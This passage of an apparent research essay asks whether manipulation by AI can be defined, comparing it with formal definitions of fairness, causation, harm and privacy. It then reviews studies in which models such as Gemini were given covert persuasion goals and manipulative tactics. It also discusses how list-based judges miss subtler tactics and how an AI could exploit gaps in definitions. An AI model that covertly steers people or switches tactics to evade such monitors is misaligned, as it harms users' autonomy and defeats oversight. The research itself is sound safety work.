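- *Error rate balance.* People who don't reoffend are equally likely to get a high-risk label whichever group they belong to, and people who do reoffend are equally likely to get a low-risk label.

Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met the first two standards and failed the third. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Together with ProPublica's figures, those rates imply that about 63% of black defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended, compared with about 59% of white defendants with the same label.

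She then proved that this pattern was no accident. Let $p$ be the proportion of a group that reoffends (its base rate), and PPV the proportion of high-risk labels that turn out to be right. FPR is the proportion of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label, and FNR is the proportion of reoffenders who get a low-risk one. Out of $N$ people, $p(1-\text{FNR})N$ get a high-risk label correctly and $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}\,N$ get one wrongly. By the definition of PPV, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong labels for every correct one. Therefore

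$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| Base rate | Reoffenders | Correct high-risk labels | Wrong high-risk labels | Non-reoffenders | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
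| 0.5 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 700 | 0.17 |

An innocent member of the first group is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label. Better programming can't remove the conflict, except in extreme cases such as software that never mislabels anyone as high-risk.

The theorem doesn't settle which standard matters more. The maxim "treat like cases alike" doesn't help, because two people can be alike in their risk score or alike in what they go on to do. Philosophers disagree about this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes. Brian Hedden thinks calibration is the only proposed statistical standard that fairness requires, since without it the same score would be different evidence about different groups. Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires caring equally about each group, which they assess by the ratio of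 false positives to false negatives. By that measure, the software in the table treats the groups alike, because each group has as many wrong high-risk labels as wrong low-risk ones. According to the entry, this literature has a "hole at its very center" because scholars often don't say what they take fairness to require.

Some recent work measures how far a system departs from each standard instead of testing whether it meets them all. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove that if a risk score is accurate on average for the whole population, its departures from calibration and from balance, suitably weighted, add up to a "total unfairness budget". This budget is the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the reoffenders and its share of the non-reoffenders.

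In the table, suppose each person's score is the overall reoffending rate for people with the same label, which is 60% for high risk and about 27% for low risk. The budget is then $0.213\times0.208\approx0.044$. Only a quarter of it comes from the unequal false-positive rates. The rest arises because people labeled low risk have a 40% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 17% chance in the second. A developer who adjusts the scores without making them more accurate can only move unfairness from one place to another, and making them less accurate increases the total. But the budget is a net figure, so departures in opposite directions can cancel out and hide a lot of unfairness.

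Others try to satisfy more than one standard. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated but require equal error rates only in the decisions based on them. This is possible under certain conditions, but Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions, so a decision to detain someone would be right more often in one group than in the other. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that developers should keep all the conflicting metrics because each represents what some people mean by fairness. They cite work by Bell and colleagues, who examined 18 real datasets and found many models that came close to meeting several standards at once, though how encouraging this is depends on how large a gap one will tolerate.

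Ben Green doubts that fairness should be sought in equations, and his *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues for moving from formal to "substantive" fairness. He and Lily Hu had earlier objected that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness mistakes "the map for the territory". Chouldechova herself calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Even so, the theorem improved the argument about COMPAS, because before it each side could believe that decent software would satisfy both. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners have to choose their trade-offs openly, according to the setting.

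### Actual causation

Definitions of manipulation, deception and harm often contain the word "cause", so a complete specification would need to define that too. Lawyers use the but-for test, under which one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a well-known counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway.

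The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more permissive test in 2001. Roughly, it lets us change some other facts before asking the but-for question. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if Suzy threw, so her throw counts as a cause. A further condition rules out Billy's throw as a cause because his rock never hit the bottle.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case that the definition got wrong. A prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun but B never fires it, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. The definition still counts A's loading as a cause of death, because if B had fired and C hadn't, the death would have depended on whether A loaded the gun.

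Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision of the definition requires the outcome to still occur when one makes only some of the hypothetical changes. If C doesn't shoot and B behaves as he really did, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A no longer counts as a cause.

The revised definition also gave wrong answers in some cases. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already lost his nerve and never adds the poison. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of the person's survival, because it would have saved them if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation involves more than equations about what depends on what, and added a theory of defaults, which describes what normally happens.

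The 2015 version is simpler. When asking the but-for question, we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but we may not change them. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, Suzy's throw makes the difference. Holding actual facts fixed never makes A's loading matter, and it never makes the antidote matter by itself.

The answer still depends on how someone describes the situation. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If the model has one variable for which track the train takes, the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If the model has a separate variable for each track, the switch becomes a cause, because one can hold fixed that the train wasn't on the left track. Halpern removes this result by appealing to normality again, since a train sent left is normally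 on the left track.

Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. His own definition has done well by that standard. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call the Halpern-Pearl definition perhaps the most prominent current one and extend it to other kinds of models. The 2015 version is also simpler than the ones it replaced, which is a good sign because a definition that is only accumulating exceptions usually gets longer.

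### Harm

The concept of harm matters directly to manipulation, because harm seemed to distinguish making a viewer angry from making him curious. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved concepts.

On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, and the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive on either treatment. But the 20 who die on the first treatment would have died anyway, while about 10 of the 20 who die on the second would have lived without it. Survival rates alone can't explain why doctors prefer the first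 treatment.

Their measure of the harm done by an action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have had, and $U$ is the person's utility. The formula averages how much better off she would have been under the default, and counts cases where she would have been worse off as zero. If survival has utility 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

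Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worse for her than the default level, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has the meaning that Halpern gave it in 2015.

Richens and colleagues describe a case where the two definitions disagree. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to rescue him. An enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had attempted a rescue, that sharpshooter would have held his fire, but a second one would have shot the soldier instead. By the formula, the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died either way. By the rival definition, he did harm, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter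 didn't fire, and then a rescue would have saved the soldier. Holding a fact fixed in this way also gave the right answer about Suzy and the bottle.

Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction much worse than her illness. The doctor clearly harmed her, if only by accident. But if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about the drug itself, so the default should be no treatment. That default gives the right result, but only because someone who already knew the right result chose it.

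Both definitions leave the default for people to choose, and both groups of researchers consider this an advantage. Beckers and colleagues compare a man who decides not to give a friend his golf clubs with a diner who decides not to tip a waiter. The two cases can have the same causal structure and the same utilities, and differ only in what people have a right to expect. Most people would say that the first man merely failed to benefit his friend, but an American waiter who depends on tips could reasonably say that the diner harmed him. A waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip could not.

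Richens and colleagues must also choose which consequences to include. A thief who steals $1 may thereby stop another thief from stealing $2, and a soldier may shoot a prisoner to spare him death by torture. These cases also share a causal model, but the thief seems to harm his victim and the soldier arguably doesn't. For the soldier, Richens and colleagues count the worse event that his action prevented, but for the thief they ignore it. They conclude that these are different kinds of harm, and that whether someone did harm depends on which kind is meant.

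A more recent objection is that comparisons of harm can form a cycle, in which A is more harmful than B, B more harmful than C, and C more harmful than A. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses three hypothetical options for a patient with tuberculosis and ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
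| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 6 for a sixth, 3 for the rest | 3.5 |

A doctor who switches treatments whenever a patient is at least as likely to do better as to do worse will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, even though at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm by average utility, which can't produce a circle. But their definition can't distinguish a drug that kills some patients from one that merely fails to save them, and that distinction was what made the original definition attractive. Their example also counts only how often patients lose, whereas the formula above includes how much they lose. If the options have equal average utility, expected gains and losses cancel out in every comparison, and a doctor who gives extra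 weight to harm would then stay with whichever option she regarded as the default.

Researchers have not settled on one approach to defining harm formally. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still divides the definitions into causal and counterfactual accounts.

### Privacy

Differential privacy is probably the most successful formal definition of the four, partly because it covers less. It applies to a procedure $M$ that takes in people's data and publishes something, usually after adding random noise. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in only one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

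$$P(M(D)\in S)\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the output would have been almost as likely whatever that person's data had been, so it reveals little about her.

A survey about tax evasion can achieve this with coin tosses. Each person privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4, so $e^{\varepsilon}=3$ and $\varepsilon\approx1.1$. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that she evaded tax can raise that estimate to at most 25% after hearing her answer. The researchers can still estimate the overall rate. If 30% of a large sample answer "yes", about 10% are evaders.

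The guarantee holds no matter how clever the snooper is or what else he knows, and no later analysis of the answers can weaken it. Asking her again with fresh coins weakens it by a known amount, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add. Such a guarantee is very close to what Wentworth wants from a True Name. As in his example of the radio device, the part of the concept that was made precise is about what someone can learn from a signal.

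The ordinary concept of privacy also concerns who may know what. Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, developed the theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the flow of information in ways appropriate to its setting. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) explains that whether a flow is appropriate depends on who shares what, with whom, for what purpose and on what terms. A patient's doctor should see her exact test results, and adding noise to them would only endanger her. If the doctor passes them to her employer, he violates her privacy, and differential privacy doesn't explain why. *PIMENTO* (2026) describes contextual integrity as normative, because it determines whether a flow is appropriate, and differential privacy as descriptive, because it limits how much the flow reveals.

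Differential privacy also doesn't measure how much people mind a leak. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) warns that focusing narrowly on limiting leaks risks treating all information alike, when people feel differently about sensitive categories. Differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns either. A shop could learn from properly protected data which purchases go with pregnancy, then guess from a customer's own basket that she is pregnant. She might well feel that the shop had invaded her privacy, although it would have learned the same pattern without her data.

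Attempts to make the rest of the concept precise have gone less well. *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) concludes that no metric can fully capture how the elements of contextual integrity interact. Existing systems tend to use fixed norms, which researchers take from legal codes, surveys or their own judgment. But people often disagree about what violates privacy, as *Say Something Else* (2026) notes, and the norms themselves can be bad. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) points out that a theory based on established norms gives no grounds for objecting to an intrusive practice once it has become normal.

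*PIMENTO* combines the two approaches. People write the norms in ordinary language, software turns them into database rules about which information may flow, and differential privacy limits what the permitted flows reveal. This makes good use of differential privacy's precision without treating it as a full definition of privacy, though the system can be no better than the norms people write.

### How much does manipulation resemble these concepts?

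Number and fairness both support Krueger's suggestion that one word may cover several coherent notions. Manipulation is more like fairness, because people could be harmed if a developer picks the wrong notion. Separate rules against trickery and against exploiting weaknesses might also conflict. An AI can usually obey both by not trying to influence anyone, just as software that labels every defendant low risk has equal error rates, but neither would be very useful. If an AI has to tell a patient about a frightening diagnosis, for example, blunt words could overwhelm her judgment, and gentle ones could leave her with false hope. However, nobody has proved that such rules must conflict, and careful wording may often satisfy both.

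The history of defining causation is some evidence that concepts like manipulation have a coherent core that takes decades to find. The philosophical literature on manipulation has a similar pattern of definitions and counterexamples, but it is younger and may need more time. The counterexamples to definitions of causation, however, came from a few researchers who wanted a better definition. An AI with an incentive to manipulate people would search for counterexamples to exploit, and might find them much faster than anyone could repair the definition.

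Harm doesn't fit neatly into any of Krueger's categories. Its definitions have an exact structure, but people must supply a default. Harm is probably the closest of the four concepts to manipulation, whose definitions kept needing a baseline, a standard for good reasoning or an account of what the listener can expect. The need for a default also fits Armstrong's view that a working definition has to include some human values. A hospital can use clinical guidelines as the default, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to supply one for every kind of conversation people have.

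Privacy has a simple core that can be defined formally, but nobody has reduced the norms around it to a formula. Differential privacy is the only one of these definitions designed to withstand an opponent, and its designers achieved this by leaving out the question of which information flows are appropriate. Deception is probably the best candidate for a similar core of manipulation, but its formal definition still has gaps. Even a perfect ban on deception would allow a prosecutor to design an investigation to win convictions, as long as he reported every result.

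## Can measurement or learned judgment stand in for a definition?

Although there is no agreed definition of manipulation, AI companies already test their systems for it and instruct them to avoid it, and the European Union has banned some forms of it. The tests usually rely on an operational definition, which defines a concept by a procedure for measuring it, as a driving test does for fitness to drive. The usual procedure for manipulation is to list some manipulative tactics and count how often they appear in a conversation.

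### Counting eight tactics

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Each participant considered a question about public policy, investing or health supplements. One of the British policy questions was whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again.

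About a third of them learned from cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics with half of these participants. With the other half, they gave it the same goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Participants could then act on their final view, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a cash bonus to a campaign group. The groups, investment funds and supplements were all fictitious.

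The researchers chose eight tactics, which they call manipulative cues:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- turning someone against another group of people
- making her doubt the people and institutions around her, such as the news media
- making her doubt her own perception or memory
- making false promises
- pressing her to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

Another language model acted as a judge and checked the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the covert goal.

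If the cues changed people's minds, the instruction to use them should have made a large difference. The table shows how many of the participants who started on the opposite side switched.

| Subject | Cards | AI with only a covert goal | AI told to use the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instruction more than tripled the share of responses with a cue but had no statistically significant effect on how many people changed sides. On health, the instruction did affect how many changed sides, although an AI with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful on that subject.

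The cues also differed in how they correlated with persuasion. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on the people and institutions around them or maligned another group. These correlations are exploratory and don't show that appeals to guilt backfire, since Gemini may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting.

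Counting cues therefore doesn't measure how much influence an AI has. Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure, which counts changed minds, "persuasive efficacy" because a good argument changes minds too, so the count doesn't show whether the influence was manipulative. They recommend testing for both cues and efficacy. They also recommend testing in each setting where people will use a system, since participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

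### Scoring fifteen tactics

A longer list might capture more of the concept. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations for 15 strategies, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Some, such as fabricating facts, faking authority or blurring the meaning of a term, distort information. Others, such as flattery, emotional blackmail or making someone dependent on the AI, exploit emotions. The last group conceals a strategy, for example by making a small concession to distract from the real goal or posing as neutral while steering the conversation.

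The researchers ran 13 language models through 1,000 scenarios, such as advising someone who can't decide between two smartwatches. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, simulated the user for four turns, and another copy of it judged the results. Four models, from Google and three Chinese companies, averaged total scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of similar general ability, scored lower, so capable models don't have to score badly.

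The design makes high scores likely. Each tested model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and had to write a plan to achieve the goal before each reply. The judge could read these plans and was told to count even "one extra empathetic sentence" as manipulation if the model had planned it, and not to give a score of zero lightly. A model that planned as instructed therefore gave the judge grounds for a higher score. This is a fair way to find out what models do under pressure to reach a goal, but it provides little evidence about how often they manipulate people in ordinary use.

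Yue and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and how well the simulated user kept its independence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge gave both scores and the researchers had told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted the user's weaknesses. Simulated users may also bring out more manipulation than real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini on simulated participants instead of real ones, the share of responses with a cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when Gemini was instructed to use cues, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it wasn't.

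One result does agree with DeepMind's experiment. The most frequent strategies had little association with the user's loss of independence, while some rare ones, such as fabricating facts and faking authority, were associated with a sharp loss. A total count of strategies would rate an AI that often flatters people as more manipulative than one that occasionally invents a medical study.

### How well the judges agree

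Both research teams checked their judges against human raters. For each of the eight cues, Akbulut and colleagues collected clear examples of responses that did or did not contain it and had two to five outside experts label them. Their judge agreed with the experts 94.8% of the time.

They then collected harder cases, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked two people to label each one. On these, the judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time, compared with an expected 50% for a coin toss. When the judge marked a cue as present, the human labels agreed about 70% of the time.

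Experts also labelled a small sample of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for less than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below about 0.67. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with ordinary raters.

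Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable version of the concept than ordinary raters have. They may be right, but an alpha of 0.15 mostly shows how little raters agree about these cases, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. Raters would surely agree more often about ordinary conversations. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, because the same judge produced both figures, but neither figure is precise.

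Raters in the other study also differed widely. Fourteen people scored 1,680 conversations, with two people scoring each one. Some gave totals ranging from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's totals mostly fell between 20 and 40. After adjusting for each person's scoring habits, Yue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.459 between the human and AI scores, which they call strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores.

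The definitions of the cues help explain the disagreement. In DeepMind's list, appealing to fear means causing "excessive" negative emotions by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, and scapegoating means laying blame "unfairly". Two raters who disagree about how dangerous facial recognition is will also disagree about whether a warning about it exaggerates the danger. These definitions still depend on a standard of fitting fear or fair blame, which theories of manipulation as trickery also need, and each rater supplies their own.

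### What a list of tactics misses

DeepMind's list of eight cues omits choosing facts to favour one side, though the cards and both versions of the AI gave everyone in the experiment one-sided information. Armstrong's valet, whose photos were all genuine, would score zero. When Gemini had only a covert goal, more than nine in ten of its responses contained no cue, yet every response could serve a goal that the participant didn't know about.

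A list can also cover conduct that isn't manipulative. One of the eight cues is making someone doubt the information she gets from others. An AI could meet that description by truthfully warning a woman that a website sells fake cancer cures. In some of DeepMind's simulated conversations, Gemini had no side to promote and was supposed to help the participant decide. The judge still found cues in 1.9% of its responses, and creating this kind of doubt made up a larger share of those cues than when Gemini was trying to persuade.

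Yue and colleagues found a similar problem when they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency fell, but its scores for posing as neutral and blurring the meaning of terms rose. They suggest that the increases may reflect more cautious wording, not harmful manipulation. If so, the judge was penalising the model for some of the balance it had been told to show. Across all the models, users kept more of their independence when the score for posing as neutral was higher.

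A longer list of tactics is less likely to miss manipulation but more likely to flag innocent remarks, and no list can anticipate everything a capable system might try. Two of the 15 strategies in *CogManip*, flatly denying what the user remembers and refusing to admit an obvious error, never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think that safety training probably penalises such blunt tactics and that models use subtler ones instead. They didn't test this explanation, but a system trained to avoid listed tactics could be expected to switch to others if it still had a reason to influence people.

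Lists of tactics can still help warn people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat window that labels 17 tactics, such as flattery and appeals to authority, and explains what hidden incentive each may serve. In a test with 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than those who didn't. One participant in an earlier trial had sensed that the AI was pushing them but "didn't know how", and found that the labels made it more apparent.

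The warnings covered both the tactics and the hidden incentives, so the result doesn't show how much the list of tactics contributed. The researchers also knew in advance that the AI had a harmful objective. Someone who built the same tool for a commercial chatbot would first have to discover the chatbot's objective, and a wrong guess might scare people away from good advice.

Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. That definition works well for an experiment about disclosure, but it has the same weakness as other hidden-influence theories. A developer who used it to train an AI not to manipulate people could meet the requirement by publishing the objective somewhere and changing nothing else.

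### How companies and the law word the rule

AI companies mostly state the rule against manipulation in ordinary language and expect their systems to interpret it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, defines manipulation as trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition concerns how the influence works, so Claude can break the rule without harming anyone.

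Anthropic also lists what is allowed, as one of Armstrong's commenters had suggested. Claude may change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations, making well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not offer bribes or exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. A separate rule against deception covers misleading people through technically true statements or selective emphasis, so the valet's trick would break that rule even if it didn't count as manipulation.

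The document relies heavily on the words "legitimate" and "relevant", and its own examples show how much judgment it takes to apply them. In one, a man whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether he could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight gives a clarity he didn't have at the time. Claude is then choosing what to emphasise to comfort him, while following a rule against misleading him by selective emphasis. Most people could do this well, even though hardly anyone could write down a procedure for it.

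These rules cover only Claude's own attempts to influence people. If a user wants help manipulating someone else, Anthropic tells Claude to decide by weighing the likely harm. A report on manipulative tactics may be fine, but helping someone manipulate another person into self-harm is not.

OpenAI took a different approach in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, around five core values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

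That is a positive aim, and it concerns the person's abilities rather than the AI's methods. It would count against an AI that made its users dependent by entirely honest means, which a rule about illegitimate methods could miss. It is less useful for judging a single conversation, because one piece of flattery hardly changes anyone's ability to choose. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also ruled out letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, which addresses how people use an AI more than its effect on them.

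Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold. It prohibits an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions hold:

1. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. They lead someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
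3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second clause prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Akbulut and colleagues say the Act defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The harm condition separates the Act most clearly from the companies' rules. But the first clause also requires a particular kind of technique, and that clause's second condition requires a baseline, an estimate of what the person would otherwise have decided.

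The article uses the word "manipulative" without defining it. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices say that manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice, and contrast them with lawful persuasion. They add that nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. This guidance is useful to a court, but a developer who tried to build it into a machine would still have to specify what undermines autonomy.

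| Rule or test | What it looks at | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution, for Claude's own influence | Whether the means are legitimate | No |
| OpenAI's 2026 value of human agency | Whether people become better able to choose for themselves | No |
| DeepMind's count of cues | Whether listed tactics appear | No, but a separate measure tracks changed minds |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | The technique, its effect on the decision, and the result | Yes |

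Requiring harm makes sense for a law that can ban a product, because without that requirement the law might ban a great deal of advertising. But the requirement is awkward for a developer who wants to test a system before releasing it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that developers can observe the system's behaviour at that stage but not its effects on the public, and that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a system would cause it.

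It also makes slow influence hard to prosecute. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers how a chatbot used for therapy could reinforce someone's low mood over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind. He also doubts that telling people they are talking to a machine helps, and cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust in it. This is compatible with Smith and colleagues' findings, because their warnings told people what the AI was doing and why, not just that it was an AI.

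### Learning the concept from examples

Krueger's fallback was to have people label conversations as manipulative or not, then train a model to predict the labels. No one would have to write a definition, and the model could use features that people recognise but can't describe.

The labels have to come from people, though, and the raters in both studies often disagreed. More labels would correct for carelessness but not for raters who mean different things by "manipulative". Suppose one rater calls influence manipulative if it is hidden, another if it involves pressure, and a third if it tricks someone. By majority vote, the valet's photos and the mother's guilt trip are manipulative, but nagging isn't, because only the second rater calls it manipulative. A model trained on these majority votes would learn the third rater's concept, and the developer couldn't tell from the votes that the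 other two raters don't share it.

Examples also have to be hard enough to teach a model the intended concept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have "overdetermined answers", so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Training data can have the same fault. If every manipulative conversation in a dataset is also rude, a model can label them all correctly by detecting rudeness, and will then miss polite manipulation.

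Even a correct label can be ambiguous, because it depends on what the rater noticed. This is part of a wider problem called concept alignment, or getting a machine to describe a situation in the same terms as the people it learns from. Rane, Ho and colleagues studied this problem in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), where a machine infers what someone wants from what she does. If she walks the long way round because she hasn't noticed a shortcut, a machine that assumes she saw it will conclude that she dislikes it. They showed that ignoring such differences between how the person and the machine see a situation leads to systematic mistakes about people's values, and that a machine can reduce these mistakes by inferring a person's concepts and values together. Human participants in an experiment reasoned about other people's behaviour in a similar way.

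A rater who marks a flattering conversation as harmless might likewise have noticed the flattery and thought it acceptable, or have missed it. If the training data doesn't show which, a machine will learn either that flattery is acceptable or that it is acceptable only when unnoticed. Developers could reduce the problem by asking raters to point out each tactic before judging it. But they would then have to decide which tactics to ask about, so they would again be relying on a list.

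Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) give some reason for optimism in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They trained AI agents on people's judgments of short descriptions of actions, covering values such as honesty and fairness. Agents that grouped actions as people do made fewer harmful choices while learning and generalized better to new actions. This suggests that a system needs fewer examples if it already represents the world much as people do. However, short descriptions already pick out the features that matter, and finding those features is most of the difficulty in a long conversation.

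### Would a machine arrive at the same concept?

Machines may come to share many human concepts without special effort. Under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds studying the same world tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. He reasons that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. Any mind trying to predict a football match, for example, has reason to track the ball's position and speed but can ignore the position of each molecule in the ball, which has almost no effect on the match.

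Some research on neural networks fits the hypothesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that as models become larger and more capable, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar, even when some were trained on pictures and others on text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that translates one text model's internal representations into another's without training on matched pairs. This would be very difficult if the two models had organised language in unrelated ways.

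The evidence is weaker for moral concepts than for footballs. Language models learn from much the same human writing, so they might share a concept because they all learned it from people, not because any mind that learns about the world would form it. This matters less for today's chatbots, which learn from people, than for a future system that learns mainly by acting in the world. If Byrnes is right that the concept of manipulation depends on a false picture of the will, capable minds could also converge on a different concept from the one people meant.

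If manipulation were as natural a category as "football", one would expect experts, ordinary people and language models to agree about it without much training. In DeepMind's 2026 figures, they agreed on the clear cases but hardly at all on the hard ones. This doesn't refute the hypothesis that manipulation is a natural category, since natural categories can have vague edges, as "mountain" does. But vague edges matter more in alignment, because an AI may have an incentive to find the borderline cases.

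### Do language models already understand manipulation well enough?

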